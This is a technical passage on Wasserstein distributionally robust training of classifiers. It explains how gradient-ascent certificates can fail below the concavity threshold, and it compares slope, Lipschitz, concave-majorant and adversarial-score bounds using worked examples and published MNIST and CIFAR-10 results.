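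If all the data are at 0, where the slope is zero, the best penalty is below 1 for every positive radius, as noted earlier, so every positive radius is large. This agrees with the unit of length G/L, which is zero here.

At ρ = 0.5 the true worst-case risk is 0.4597 and the best penalty is 0.8415. At this penalty the clean point is a local minimum of the inner objective, but the gradient there is zero, so gradient ascent started from that point does not move and returns a surrogate of 0 instead of 0.0390. The computed certificate is then 0.8415 · 0.5 = 0.4207, which is less than the risk it should bound.

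Lowering the penalty makes this worse. At γ = 0.5 and the same radius, the true bound is 0.67, but the computed bound is 0.25. Searching for the γ with the lowest certificate is harmless when the inner maximum is exact, but here it would lead to γ = 0 and a certificate of zero for every radius, because the computed certificate is lowest where ascent fails most badly. The achieved radius is also wrong, since the computed transport cost is zero when ascent has not moved any point.

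By contrast, the best penalty for the quadratic loss Lz²/2 exceeds L at every radius, so no radius counts as large. Classifiers trained with cross-entropy are usually closer to the cosine in this respect, since their loss grows at most linearly in the input.

### Ties and jumps

Duality still holds at large radii, and each penalty γ gives a valid upper bound when the surrogate is exact. But computing the surrogate can fail, and a given penalty may not correspond to a particular worst-case distribution.

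The logistic model with weights of length 4 has both problems. As the penalty γ falls past 2, the best move for each point jumps from 0.04 towards the boundary to 1.96, which takes the point well across it. The achieved radius ρ̂ therefore jumps from about 0.001 to 1.92. At γ = 2 the two moves are equally good, so no fixed penalty determines a unique distribution for the radii in between. At ρ = 0.5, for example, the worst-case distribution moves about a quarter of the mass across the boundary and leaves the rest near where it started, which gives an expected loss of 1.02.

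Gradient ascent from the clean point does not make this jump. At γ = 1 it stops after moving 0.11 and returns a surrogate of 0.022, while the true maximum, at a distance of about 4, is 4.0. The computed certificate for ρ = 0.5 is therefore 0.52, about half the true risk. With the true surrogate it would be 4.5, which is valid but more than four times too high. A point that the model classifies correctly with some confidence is enough to cause this failure, whereas the cosine example depends on a gradient of exactly zero.

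*Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) lists the possibility of several competing maximisers as a limitation of the 2018 approach. Users can accept this ambiguity or raise the penalty until it disappears, but the paper notes that the method then handles only small, local perturbations.

Jumps in the maximiser also affect training. When the penalty is above the threshold, a small change in the parameters moves each maximiser by a small, bounded amount. Below the threshold, the same change can break a tie the other way and move the worst-case input to the opposite side of the boundary, so the next training step uses the gradient at a very different point.

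### Convergence below the threshold

The convergence theorem of Sinha and colleagues has γ − L in two denominators, so it gives no rate when γ is at or below L. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove a different result that holds at every positive penalty. They assume that the loss is convex in θ and that its gradients with respect to θ have bounded length. For a given model, the adversarial error is the amount by which the penalised loss at the perturbed points falls short of the true average surrogate. After H steps of projected gradient descent, the average of the parameters has a robust objective within

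C/√H + (average adversarial error over the run)

of the minimum, where C depends on the gradient bound and on the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones.

This is because, with the perturbed points held fixed, the penalised loss is a convex function of θ that never exceeds the robust objective. At the current model, it is lower than that objective by exactly the adversarial error. Its gradient there is therefore an approximate subgradient of the robust objective, accurate enough for descent up to that error.

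Longer training removes the first term but not the second. In the logistic example at γ = 1, the adversarial error is almost 4 for a model whose ordinary loss is 0.018, so a bound of this kind would permit almost any outcome. Neural networks also violate the convexity assumption. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues expect similar behaviour near local minima but do not prove it.

Cheng and colleagues treat the adversary's whole transport map as a variable and update it alongside the model's parameters, which avoids solving the inner problem again for each model. Under additional conditions on the loss, which differ between their settings, they prove convergence to an approximately stationary point at every penalty, within a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε² for an accuracy of ε. But stationarity is a weak property. In the cosine example at γ = 0.8415, leaving all the data at 0 is stationary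 for the adversary, and that choice produced the false certificate.

*Riemannian ascent–descent for nonconvex nonconcave minimax landscapes* (2026) also relies on a condition that holds only near a solution. It targets a saddle point within one basin of the landscape, not a global one.

### True bounds that are useless

Keeping γ greater than L avoids all the failures above but gives a loose bound. For a non-negative loss, the certificate is then at least γρ, which exceeds Lρ. If the loss never exceeds M, then M is already a valid bound that requires no computation, and the certificate can improve on it only when ρ < M/L.

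In their main MNIST experiment, Sinha and colleagues multiplied the full squared distance by a penalty of 0.37. For a loss between 0 and 1, a certificate at this penalty would be useless once the average squared move exceeded 2.7, which is a 2-Wasserstein radius of 1.65. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 is a move of length 2.8. To cover a change of 0.3 in every pixel, the penalty would have to be below 0.014, a twenty-sixth of the one they used. Bounds that use only the slope of the loss need no inner maximisation and have no such threshold.

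### Searching harder for the maximum

It often helps to restart gradient ascent from many random points and keep the best result. In the cosine example, a tiny random nudge away from 0 is enough, because the clean point is a local minimum and ascent climbs away from it. Restarts can only raise the computed surrogate, and never above its true value, so they reduce the error in a false certificate but do not show that the error is gone.

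In high dimensions, a random start may also be very unlikely to help. For the logistic model at γ = 1, ascent reaches the higher maximum only if it starts more than 0.53 of the way towards the boundary. If the input has 784 coordinates and the start is a random point at distance 1 from the data point, the start's component towards the boundary is typically about 1/28, or 0.036, so the required start is about 15 standard deviations out. A long first step along the gradient would work here because the model is linear, but for a network nobody knows the right direction in advance.

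The best evidence for restarts was the experiment by Mądry and colleagues, in which 100,000 random starts led to maxima of similar height. *MixTrain* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) challenges the conclusion that no gradient-based attack could do much better. Its attack computes two parallel linear functions that bound the network's output from below and above in a small region around the current input. Their shared slope, called the interval gradient, describes the whole region, whereas an ordinary gradient describes a single point. The attack follows interval gradients to a promising region, then runs the usual projected gradient attack from there.

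They tested the interval attack on two fully connected MNIST networks trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues, at a radius of 0.3 per pixel. With the same running time, the success rate on 1,024 test images rose from 39.2% with the projected gradient attack to 56.2% with the interval attack on the smaller network, and from 34.4% to 44.4% on the larger one. When they repeated the experiment with 100,000 starts, the projected gradient attack again found low, tightly clustered losses, while the interval attack found many much higher ones. Agreement between random restarts is therefore poor evidence that they have found the global maximum. The experiment used a pointwise adversary and simple networks, but WRM's inner loop has the same weakness, and it starts from the clean image with no random offset.

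A stronger attack is not necessarily better for training. Wang and colleagues also trained a small network against their interval attack, and it had not converged well after 12 hours, whereas training against the ordinary attack quickly reached 89.3% accuracy under attack.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues use a property of the true worst case to detect when gradient ascent has missed a maximum. Under a squared Euclidean cost, swapping the destinations of two points moved by an optimal adversary never reduces their total squared distance. If it did, the adversary could produce the same perturbed distribution at a lower transport cost. Their example in the plane has a loss with two long, narrow hills of heights 200 and 500, a penalty of 3 per unit of squared distance, and two data points, (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Gradient ascent takes the first point to (2.17, 1.98) on the lower hill and the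 second to (−3.96, −2.00) on the higher one. The squared distances add up to 36.6, and swapping the destinations would reduce the total to 28.0. Ascent did miss the maximum for the first point, whose penalised loss is about 126 where ascent stopped and about 415 at the second point's destination.

Because of this waste, the adversarial error is at least the penalty times the average squared distance that the best reassignment of destinations would save. A positive bound proves that ascent has missed the maximum, but ascent can also miss it when the bound is zero. For example, with all the data at 0 under the cosine loss, an adversary that moves nothing wastes no transport and still misses the maximum.

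Their remedy is to share the results of ascent across the data points in a batch. The algorithm runs ascent from every point, moves each one to whichever destination in the batch gives it the highest penalised loss, and repeats. If the data come from a distribution with positive density everywhere, then for any positive penalty the probability of finding near-optimal perturbations tends to 1 as the batch grows. Because this result holds in the limit, it does not certify the output for a particular batch of images.

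Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Gradient Flow Sampler-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that WRM's inner loop is the noise-free case of a sampling algorithm. Restoring the noise lets the perturbed points wander. One of their samplers also adds a birth–death step, which helps the search escape local optima by removing points in poor regions and duplicating those in good ones. The noise also changes the problem by replacing the single worst input with a distribution over bad inputs.

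### The MNIST experiments of 2018

Sinha and colleagues tested their method on both sides of the threshold. They trained a convolutional network with smooth ELU units on MNIST, once with a penalty of 0.37 per unit of squared distance (0.04 · C₂) and once with 0.18 (0.02 · C₂), where C₂ = 9.21 is the mean Euclidean norm of an image. At the higher penalty, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. At the lower penalty, strong concavity failed for more than 10% of them.

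These shares matter because the certificate is an average. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and M, and ascent is exact wherever the inner problem passes the test for concavity. Then missed maxima can lower the computed certificate by at most 0.02M in the first case, but by 0.1M or more in the second. Cross-entropy has no upper bound, so missed maxima on even a few images could lower the certificate by more than this.

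The comparison included four other ways of training:

- ordinary training;
- the fast gradient method, which perturbs each image with one step based on a linear approximation of the loss;
- an iterated version of the fast gradient method;
- the projected gradient training of Mądry and colleagues.

In the main comparison, Sinha and colleagues trained the three competing adversarial models with Euclidean perturbations matched in size to WRM's achieved radius. All five models classified at least 99% of clean test images correctly, so the differences appeared only under attack. They attacked each model with the one-step, iterated and projected gradient methods, limiting the perturbation in either the Euclidean or the maximum norm.

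At the higher penalty, all the adversarially trained models did better than the ordinary one. WRM was the most robust in both the Euclidean and maximum norms, even against the projected gradient attack used to train one of the other methods. At the lower penalty, where the attacks were larger, the differences between the methods were less apparent. In a separate test, they trained WRM at a range of penalties and attacked all the models with the same adversary. Lowering the training penalty brought diminishing gains, which they link to the inner problem becoming harder to solve.

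They then trained the other methods with perturbations limited in the maximum norm, while WRM kept its Euclidean cost. With small training budgets, WRM matched the other methods. With large ones, it did better on clean images and against imperceptible attacks in both norms, but worse against large attacks, especially in the maximum norm. Part of this difference may come from how they matched the budgets. They set the other methods' budget to the average size of WRM's largest pixel change, which is high because Euclidean perturbations concentrate on relatively few pixels. The other methods could change every pixel by that amount, so they trained against much larger total changes. The trends were similar when WRM used the squared maximum norm as its cost, with a proximal algorithm that has no convergence guarantee.

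Sinha and colleagues also plotted the certificate at the lower penalty against the worst-case loss on test images. They estimated that loss with the same kind of gradient ascent used to compute the certificate, so the check is not fully independent. Where the inner problem is not concave, gradient ascent can miss the maximum and make both curves too low, so the certificate may be false even if it stays above the measured loss.

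They describe the method as a heuristic for large adversarial budgets and call the efficient training of certifiably secure systems in that regime "an important open question". They also doubt whether large attacks in the maximum norm are a useful test, since these can make an image unrecognisable to people. That objection is fair for the largest budgets, but many changes that are large by the slope criterion still look small, as the confident logistic model shows.

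### Tests by other groups

Wang and colleagues compared WRM with their own method, MixTrain, which trains on a mixture of the ordinary loss and a computed upper bound on the worst-case loss. They used projected gradient attacks in the maximum norm, and recorded the percentage of test images that each network still classified correctly:

| Network and radius | Ordinary training | WRM | Pointwise training | MixTrain |
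|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small MNIST network, 0.1 | 0.8 | 58.5 | 96.0 | 96.3 |
| Small MNIST network, 0.3 | not listed | 0 | 89.3 | 87.3 |
| Large MNIST network, 0.1 | 26.8 | 70.1 | 96.7 | 98.2 |
| Large MNIST network, 0.3 | not listed | 0.1 | did not converge | 89.4 |
| Small CIFAR-10 network, 0.0348 | 18.6 | 11.3 | 54.3 | 54.6 |
| Large CIFAR-10 network, 0.0348 | 14.3 | 13.7 | 63.6 | 63.5 |
| Residual CIFAR-10 network, 0.0348 | 22.6 | 17.7 | did not converge | 61.0 |

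WRM helped on MNIST at a radius of 0.1 but gave no protection at 0.3. On CIFAR-10 it did slightly worse than ordinary training. Wang and colleagues conclude that distributional training gives a useful bound only for very small perturbations, such as a Euclidean length of 0.1, and becomes ineffective at larger ones, such as 0.1 per pixel.

The figures come from the proposers of a competing method, and the test favours methods trained for the maximum norm. WRM was trained with a Euclidean penalty. On MNIST, changing every pixel by 0.1 gives a perturbation 28 times as long as a Euclidean move of 0.1, so the proposers' two examples differ in size as well as in norm. WRM's results also depend on the penalty, which does not correspond to any fixed attack radius. Even so, the CIFAR-10 radius of 0.0348, measured in rescaled pixel values, is only about two of the 255 steps of brightness. WRM leaves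 the network no safer than ordinary training at that radius, so it is not a practical defence against the attack.

Two of their criticisms are overstated. The dual inequality gives an upper bound at every radius, although the bound is hard to compute and loose. They also write that distributional training cannot support ReLU networks, but Sinha and colleagues showed that the algorithm runs on such networks, though without the guarantee.

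The method did better in more recent tests. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with gradient ascent from the clean image, which is WRM's inner loop, at penalties too low for any guarantee. They attacked the models with Euclidean perturbations of length up to 0.5, using projected gradient steps and the stronger AutoAttack suite. The last row of the table is for their second method, in which the adversary's moves come from the gradient of a neural network that is convex in its input. This rules out wasteful transport by construction.

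| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Projected gradient attack (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.12 | 14.76 | 0.20 |
| Ascent from the clean image | 90.08 | 52.41 | 48.86 |
| Pointwise training | 90.05 | 53.37 | 50.26 |
| Ascent with shared destinations | 91.39 | 55.31 | 54.47 |
| Convex network | 91.41 | 58.11 | 57.71 |

Ascent from the clean image did almost as well as pointwise training and far better than no defence, so a training method can remain useful when its guarantee no longer holds. Unlike the 2018 comparison by Wang and colleagues, this comparison tested the method in the norm it trains for. Sharing destinations raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.6 percentage points but made training take nearly three times as long (3,612 seconds instead of 1,320).

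Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues attribute the gains to less wasteful transport, and their two methods do waste the least, but the pattern does not hold for the other methods. In the same test, Xu and Zhu's birth–death sampler wasted about seven times as much transport as plain ascent, yet its accuracy under AutoAttack was slightly higher, at 50.37%. Finding higher maxima may matter more than avoiding waste.

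They also write that the small difference between the two attacks, 0.4 points for the convex network, "certifies" that the robustness is genuine. The small difference is good evidence that the network's robustness to the weaker attack is not merely due to gradient masking. But each attack gives only an upper limit on the accuracy under the best possible attack, and both limits can be too high even when they agree.

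## Bounds built from gradients, Lipschitz constants and growth rates

The fixed-penalty relaxation requires finding a global maximum over inputs for every data point, which gradient ascent may miss at large radii. Three other relaxations try to avoid that search by using the slope of the loss at the data, its steepest slope anywhere, or the amount it can grow within a given distance. In this section, V(δ) is the worst-case risk over the p-Wasserstein ball of radius δ, so V(0) is the ordinary expected loss.

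### The slope at zero

Suppose the adversary moves a data point by a short vector v of length r. The loss changes by about ⟨∇ℓ(z), v⟩. This is largest when v points along the gradient, where it equals Gr, with G the length of the gradient at that point. The adversary then has to divide its budget among the data points, so it maximises the average of Gr while the average of r^p stays at or below δ^p. Hölder's inequality gives

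average of Gr ≤ δΥ, where Υ = (average of G^q)^(1/q) and 1/p + 1/q = 1,

with equality when r is proportional to G^(q−1). To first order, therefore,

V(δ) = V(0) + δΥ + a remainder that shrinks faster than δ.

Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, prove this for orders p strictly between 1 and ∞. They assume that the gradient is continuous and grows no faster than the (p−1)-th power of the input's length. The loss may be non-convex, and its gradient need not be Lipschitz. The result excludes order 1 because an order-1 adversary can raise the expected loss by moving a tiny share of the mass a long way, to where the gradient at the data does not predict the loss.

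If two data points have gradient lengths 1 and 7 and p = 2, then Υ is the root mean square of these lengths, 5, and the best moves have lengths δ/5 and 7δ/5. These moves raise the average loss by 5δ, while a pointwise adversary, which moves both points by δ, raises it by only 4δ.

*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) uses the dual problem to show that the initial slope is the smallest multiplier that is optimal at zero budget. When the cost is half the squared distance, no finite multiplier is optimal at zero budget, because V rises like Υ√(2ρ). At small positive radii the best penalty is about Υ/δ, which explains the 1/δ scaling in the earlier examples.

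Bartl and colleagues also find that, for small δ, robust training shifts the best parameters in proportion to δ but improves worst-case risk over the best ordinary model only by order δ². If several models minimise the ordinary loss, the one with the smallest Υ is best to first order. This case matters for large networks, which can often fit the same data in many ways.

### How far the linear estimate holds

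Bartl and colleagues propose Υ as a measure of a neural network's robustness that does not depend on any attack algorithm. It can mislead when the radius isn't small. Consider again logistic regression with every data point on the correct side of the boundary, at distance 1 from it. With p = 2 and δ = 1:

| Length of θ | Ordinary loss | Υ | Linear estimate | True worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
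| 2 | 0.127 | 0.238 | 0.365 | 0.693 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.072 | 0.090 | 1.02 |

The more confident model looks more than three times as robust when judged by its gradient, but its worst-case risk is higher. The linear estimate can also be too high. For the loss 1 − cos z with all the data at π/2, it predicts a rise of 1 at δ = 1, while the true rise is sin 1 ≈ 0.84. The estimate is therefore not an upper bound at any prescribed radius.

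A smoothness constant L limits the error. The loss departs from its tangent plane by at most Lr²/2 after a move of length r, so for p = 2, averaging over the data gives

|V(δ) − V(0) − δΥ| ≤ Lδ²/2.

The error is at most Lδ/(2Υ) relative to δΥ. This bound is 25% at δ = Υ/(2L), a radius that the fixed-penalty guarantee always covers. The linear estimate is therefore known to be accurate in roughly the range where the inner problem is already easy.

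Adding the correction turns the estimate into a certificate that holds at every radius:

V(δ) ≤ V(0) + δΥ + Lδ²/2.

This bound requires only gradients at the data and a proven value of L, with no inner maximisation. For the cosine loss with all the data at 0, it equals δ²/2, the same as the corrected bound of Zhu and colleagues. If the best provable L for a network is very large, the quadratic term quickly makes the bound useless as δ grows.

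Sauldubois (2026), in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, notes that Bartl and colleagues had a second-order upper bound under a condition on the Hessian, and replaces it with an exact second-order term. For an expected loss on the real line and p = 2, that term is δ²/2 times the average second derivative at the data, weighted by the squared gradient. The theorem assumes a gradient bounded away from zero, a form of strong concavity, and a reference distribution without point masses. The cosine loss at 0 violates the gradient assumption, and a finite training sample violates the assumption of no point masses. The result describes the remainder as δ shrinks and gives no bound at a fixed radius either.

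### Distributional TRADES

Bai and colleagues use the expansion to choose perturbations for training. They measure changes to an image in the maximum norm, so G becomes the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The first-order attack moves all the pixels of an image by the same amount, each in the direction that raises the loss, and images with larger gradients move further. The attack would be the fast gradient method if it moved every image equally far.

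They train with the TRADES objective, but use a 2-Wasserstein adversary in the penalty on prediction differences, which has a weight of 6. The attack uses the loss from their 2023 work that is flat on misclassified images. The TRADES penalty would be unsuitable for computing Υ because it is smallest when the perturbed image equals the clean one, so its gradient there is zero.

To divide the adversary's budget between batches, the algorithm repeats four steps. For each batch, it

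1. estimates Υ from a random tenth of the training images;
2. computes the same quantity Υ_B on the batch and sets the batch's radius to δ_B = δΥ_B/Υ;
3. runs 20 first-order attack steps, projecting onto the ball of radius δ_B;
4. updates the network with cross-entropy on the clean and perturbed images.

A batch with twice the overall sensitivity receives twice the overall radius. If the network stayed fixed and Υ were exact, the squared radii of equally large batches would average δ², so the batches together would stay within the overall budget. Splitting the data into batches weakens the attack somewhat. On the original TRADES network, accuracy was 57.6% under the full distributional attack, 64.0% under the batched one and 70.6% under a pointwise attack.

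Bai and colleagues fine-tuned five robust CIFAR-10 networks for up to 20 epochs, using 40,000 of the original training images and δ = 8/255. The table shows test accuracy in per cent before and after fine-tuning, for the best of several settings.

| Network and its original training data | Clean | Pointwise attack | Distributional attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 2019, CIFAR-10 only | 84.92 → 83.71 | 57.05 → 59.99 | 42.99 → 50.53 |
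| 2024 network, CIFAR-10 only | 86.54 → 85.44 | 60.14 → 62.12 | 43.76 → 53.42 |
| 2020 network, extra photographs | 89.48 → 85.93 | 66.44 → 63.39 | 50.99 → 52.14 |
| 2023 network A, 20 million synthetic images | 92.16 → 88.88 | 70.92 → 68.71 | 53.16 → 58.02 |
| 2023 network B, 20 million synthetic images | 92.44 → 91.45 | 70.62 → 69.19 | 52.14 → 55.93 |

Accuracy under the distributional attack rose for all five networks. The two trained only on CIFAR-10 gained the most, and they also improved against the pointwise attack. The other three lost between 1.4 and 3.1 points against the pointwise attack, so the paper's claim to maintain pointwise robustness holds for only some of the networks. Every network lost some clean accuracy. The 2020 network lost 3.6 points of clean accuracy and gained 1.2 points under the distributional attack.

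Retraining only the last layer of the TRADES network lowered its distributional accuracy in all four runs, while retraining the whole network raised it in all four. Estimating Υ afresh for each batch worked better than using a moving average, even though the estimates fluctuated more.

These figures come from a 20-step attack of the same kind used in training. Repeated small steps can follow a curved loss better than one linear step of size δ, but they are still a local search. The training method is therefore a heuristic defence, with no certificate at 8/255 or any other radius. Bai and colleagues leave training from scratch against both adversaries to future work because it requires a lot of computation.

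### The Lipschitz bound

If the slope of the loss never exceeds K, a move of length r raises the loss by at most Kr. The average move length never exceeds the p-th root of the average p-th power, so it is at most δ. Hence

V(δ) ≤ V(0) + Kδ

for every radius and every order p. This is a true upper bound, and the proof needs neither a derivative at every point nor a solution to the inner problem.

The bound is exact for a linear loss and, at order 1, for logistic regression, where K is the dual norm of the weights. In the logistic case, the adversary moves a vanishing share of the data far to the wrong side of the boundary, where the loss rises at almost its full slope. Training against this adversary is therefore the same as adding the regulariser δ‖θ‖\* to the ordinary training loss. Stefansson and colleagues list regularised logistic regression, support vector machines and ridge regression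 among the methods with such a distributional interpretation.

Higher-order Wasserstein distances penalise long moves more, so the same bound becomes loose. For the logistic model with weights of length 4 and δ = 1, the bound is 4.02. This equals the exact worst-case risk at order 1, but the worst-case risk at order 2 is 1.02.

Deep networks add two further sources of looseness. K measures the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, which may be far from any data. K is also hard to compute, so people usually multiply bounds for the separate layers, and this product can greatly exceed the true constant. Suppose one linear layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of the layers' constants is 4. With ten such pairs, the true constant is still 1 and the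 product is about a million.

If the loss lies between 0 and M, the Lipschitz bound is useless once δ exceeds M/K. With a provable K of a million and M = 1, this threshold is a radius of 0.000001. Training with a regulariser built from the layers' constants can still make a network less sensitive, even if the resulting certificate is useless.

### An exact bound for linear regression

The squared loss in linear regression has no finite Lipschitz constant, but the root-mean-square residual R behaves like a Lipschitz function of the distribution. Moving an input by v changes its residual by β·v, whose absolute value is at most ‖β‖\*‖v‖. By the triangle inequality, an adversary of order 2 can raise R to at most R + δ‖β‖\*. It reaches this value by moving each input in proportion to its residual, so the formula V(δ) = (R + δ‖β‖\*)² quoted earlier is exact at every radius.

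Minimising this expression over β is the same as minimising R + δ‖β‖\*. If the adversary's moves are measured in the maximum norm, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and the method is the square-root lasso. This regression method tends to set many coefficients to zero, and the strength of its penalty can be chosen without estimating the noise level.

Stefansson and colleagues extend the exact result to all orders from 2 to ∞. If rᵢ is the residual of data point i, the worst-case risk is the largest value of

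(1/n) Σᵢ (|rᵢ| + tᵢ‖β‖\*)² subject to ((1/n) Σᵢ tᵢ^p)^(1/p) ≤ δ,

where tᵢ ≥ 0 is the distance that the adversary moves input i. The adversary therefore never gains from splitting a data point in this problem. For the earlier pair of residuals, 0 and 2, the risk at order 4 is 5.21, between the 5.83 of order 2 and the 5 of order ∞.

An exact worst-case risk does not make every radius sensible for training. With n examples, inputs in the rows of X and outcomes in y, Stefansson and colleagues prove that β = 0 is optimal exactly when

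δ ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖/(n^(1/p)‖y‖_q).

If a single input is always 1 or −1 and the outcome equals the input, the threshold is 1 for every p. At that radius the adversary can move every input to zero, which removes all the information in it, so a model that ignores the input does as well as any other.

When there are more coefficients than examples and some β fits the data perfectly, the robust solution for small enough radii is the perfect fit with the smallest ‖β‖\*. The square-root lasso usually gives this solution up to a larger radius than higher-order methods do.

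Between these extremes, the right radius δ depends on the sample size n. With d coefficients, Stefansson and colleagues choose δ proportional to √(log d/n) and prove that the average squared prediction error on the training inputs shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n under Gaussian noise. If few coefficients are nonzero and the inputs are not too strongly correlated, the rate improves to 1/n. Neither choice of δ requires knowing the noise level. In simulations with orders 2, 3, 6 and ∞, the errors followed the predicted rates and varied only slightly with the order.

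### Growth rates and concave majorants

Chu replaces the single constant K with a curve. The growth rate Δ(z, t) is the largest rise in the loss when a data point z moves by at most t. The maximal rate Δ_max(t) is the largest such rise over all the data points. To match the transport budget, which limits the average p-th power of distance, one writes the maximal rate as a function of s = t^p:

f(s) = Δ_max(s^(1/p)).

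The least concave majorant C of f is the lowest concave function that lies on or above it. One can picture a string stretched over the graph of f. Chu's upper bound is

V(δ) − V(0) ≤ C(δ^p).

The bound holds because a move of length r raises the loss by at most f(r^p), and hence by at most C(r^p). Since C is concave, the average of C(r^p) is at most C applied to the average of r^p (Jensen's inequality), and the average of r^p is at most δ^p.

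The theorem also gives a lower bound. Let fᵢ(s) = Δ(zᵢ, s^(1/p)) be the rate for data point i, and let Sᵢ(s) be the largest value of s·fᵢ(u)/u over all u ≥ s. Then V(δ) − V(0) is at least the average of Sᵢ(δ^p). This corresponds to an adversary that gives each data point the same budget and may move only part of its mass. If it moves a share s/u of the mass to distance u^(1/p), it spends s and gains s·fᵢ(u)/u. (Chu calls Sᵢ the least star-shaped majorant, which is a weaker requirement than concavity.)

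The ten points at distance 2 from the decision boundary are an example where this approach works and slope-based bounds do not. The loss jumps from 0 to 1, so it has no Lipschitz constant, and its gradient at the data is zero. With p = 2, f(s) is 0 for s < 4 and 1 for s ≥ 4. Its concave majorant is s/4 up to s = 4, so the upper bound at δ = 1 is 0.25. The lower bound is also 0.25, so the worst-case risk is exactly 0.25.

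For the cosine loss with all the data at 0, f(s) = 1 − cos √s is already concave up to s = π², so the bound at δ = 1 is 1 − cos 1 ≈ 0.4597, which is again exact. The upper bound is exact whenever all the data sit at a single point, because the adversary can split the mass there between different distances and so reach any value on the majorant.

When the data points differ, the upper bound is loose because it takes a maximum over them, treating every point as if it were as vulnerable as the worst one at each distance. For example, with half of the data at 0 and half at π/2 under the same loss, the theorem gives a rise between 0.651 and 0.841 at δ = 1, while the true rise is 0.663. In a large image collection, a few very vulnerable images could dominate the upper bound.

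### What the growth rate costs

Chu's bound holds at every radius for which the rates are known, but the hard maximisation remains in the definition of the rate. Computing each value Δ(z, t) means solving the pointwise adversarial problem, and constructing the concave majorant requires these values for every data point over a range of distances. The pointwise problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks, and Chu acknowledges that exact rates are often intractable for complex networks.

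Replacing Δ with the result of an attack underestimates the rate and can produce a false certificate. For the cosine loss, gradient ascent from 0 finds no increase in the loss at any distance, so the majorant would be zero.

An upper bound on the growth rate is safe to use, because raising f can only raise its concave majorant. This gives a way to reuse pointwise certificates. Suppose a verification program proves that all but a share a of the test points keep their correct label under every move shorter than r₀. An adversary of order p can move at most a share (δ/r₀)^p of the mass by r₀ or more, so the worst-case error rate over the Wasserstein ball is at most

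a + (δ/r₀)^p.

With a = 10%, r₀ = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and p = 2, the bound is 14%. For the ten points, where a = 0 and r₀ = 2, the bound at δ = 1 is 25%, which is the exact value. The formula becomes useless as δ approaches r₀, and it still requires pointwise verification.

### The adversarial score

Chu bounds each layer separately to avoid computing growth rates for a whole network. An adversarial score F is a concave, non-decreasing function such that moving a layer's input by at most t, from any starting point, changes its output by at most F(t). If the earlier of two layers has score F₁ and the later has score F₂, their combined score is F₂(F₁(t)). The score of the full loss then bounds V(δ) − V(0) at every radius and for every order.

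The gain over a Lipschitz constant comes from layers whose output saturates. In the maximum norm, a layer of tanh units has the score 2 tanh(t/2), which is 1.93 at t = 4, compared with a Lipschitz bound of 4. In the Euclidean norm, the score for n units is 2√n·tanh(t/(2√n)). With 1,024 units and t = 4 it is 3.995, so a wide layer gives almost no gain unless earlier layers have made the change much larger.

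Normalisation layers also saturate, as do attention weights when their inputs are bounded. But linear layers, ReLU units and cross-entropy have scores that grow linearly and equal their Lipschitz bounds. The adversarial score for an ordinary ReLU classifier with cross-entropy is therefore the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, which is a loose bound.

Even the best possible score can be much weaker than the concave majorant, because it must hold from every starting point, not only from the data. The next table compares the methods at δ = 1 and p = 2, and each entry is the increase over the ordinary loss.

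| Loss and data | True rise | First-order estimate | Lipschitz bound | Concave majorant | Best adversarial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − cos z, all data at 0 | 0.460 | 0 | 1 | 0.460 | 0.959 |
| 1 − cos z, half at 0, half at π/2 | 0.663 | 0.707 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.959 |
| Logistic, weights of length 4 | 1.00 | 0.072 | 4 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Ten points, 0-1 loss | 0.25 | 0 | infinite | 0.25 | 1 |

For the cosine loss, the score removes only a small part of the Lipschitz bound's excess. It does better at large radii because it levels off at 2, the full range of the loss, while the Lipschitz bound keeps growing.

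Chu tested the score on a regression problem built from the Madrid road network. The inputs were the coordinates of 1,000 random junctions, and the model predicted the travel time from each to the city centre. The model had two hidden layers of 16 tanh units and used absolute error as its loss. At a radius of 0.001, the adversarial score was much lower than the Lipschitz bound throughout training, and it fluctuated less than the first-order estimate. All three rose as the training error fell.

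This is a favourable setting for the score, with tanh units, narrow layers and only two inputs. The adversary could also change the travel times, at a transport cost of 0.0001 per unit, so a radius of 0.001 allowed every travel time to shift by 10 units. The small radius therefore does not imply a small perturbation of the outcomes. The experiment shows that the score can improve on a Lipschitz bound, but not how useful it would be for a large image classifier.

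Chu's classification experiment on MNIST measures the gap between training and test accuracy. Chu's theory bounds how much adversarial training can add to a standard measure of a model class's capacity to fit noise, and the bound depends on the network's width and depth only through the layers' Lipschitz constants. Chu trained convolutional networks on 1,000 images with a one-step gradient attack, varying the width, the depth and the number of pixels. The accuracy gap did not grow sharply with width or depth, and was larger for images of 196 pixels than for those of 3,136. These results agree with the theory of generalisation but do not test how tight the certificate is at any radius.

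## Smoothing the inner maximum instead of making it concave

Gradient ascent follows a single path and can stop at a local maximum that isn't the global one. One alternative is to average over many candidate perturbations, with nearly all the weight on those that increase the model's loss most. This works at any penalty and doesn't require concavity in the input. The average is also smooth in the model's parameters, even where the maximum isn't differentiable.

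### The log-mean-exp function

Let h(z) = ℓ(θ; z) − γc(z, z₀) be the penalised loss that the adversary maximises, and let ζ be a fixed probability distribution over the allowed inputs, such as the uniform one. Log-mean-exp smoothing replaces the maximum of h with

S_μ(z₀) = μ log E_ζ[exp(h(Z)/μ)],

where μ > 0 sets the amount of smoothing. For two equally likely candidates with h = 0 and h = 1, S_μ is 0.62 at μ = 1, 0.93 at μ = 0.1 and 0.993 at μ = 0.01. As μ shrinks, the largest exponential dominates the average and S_μ rises to the maximum.

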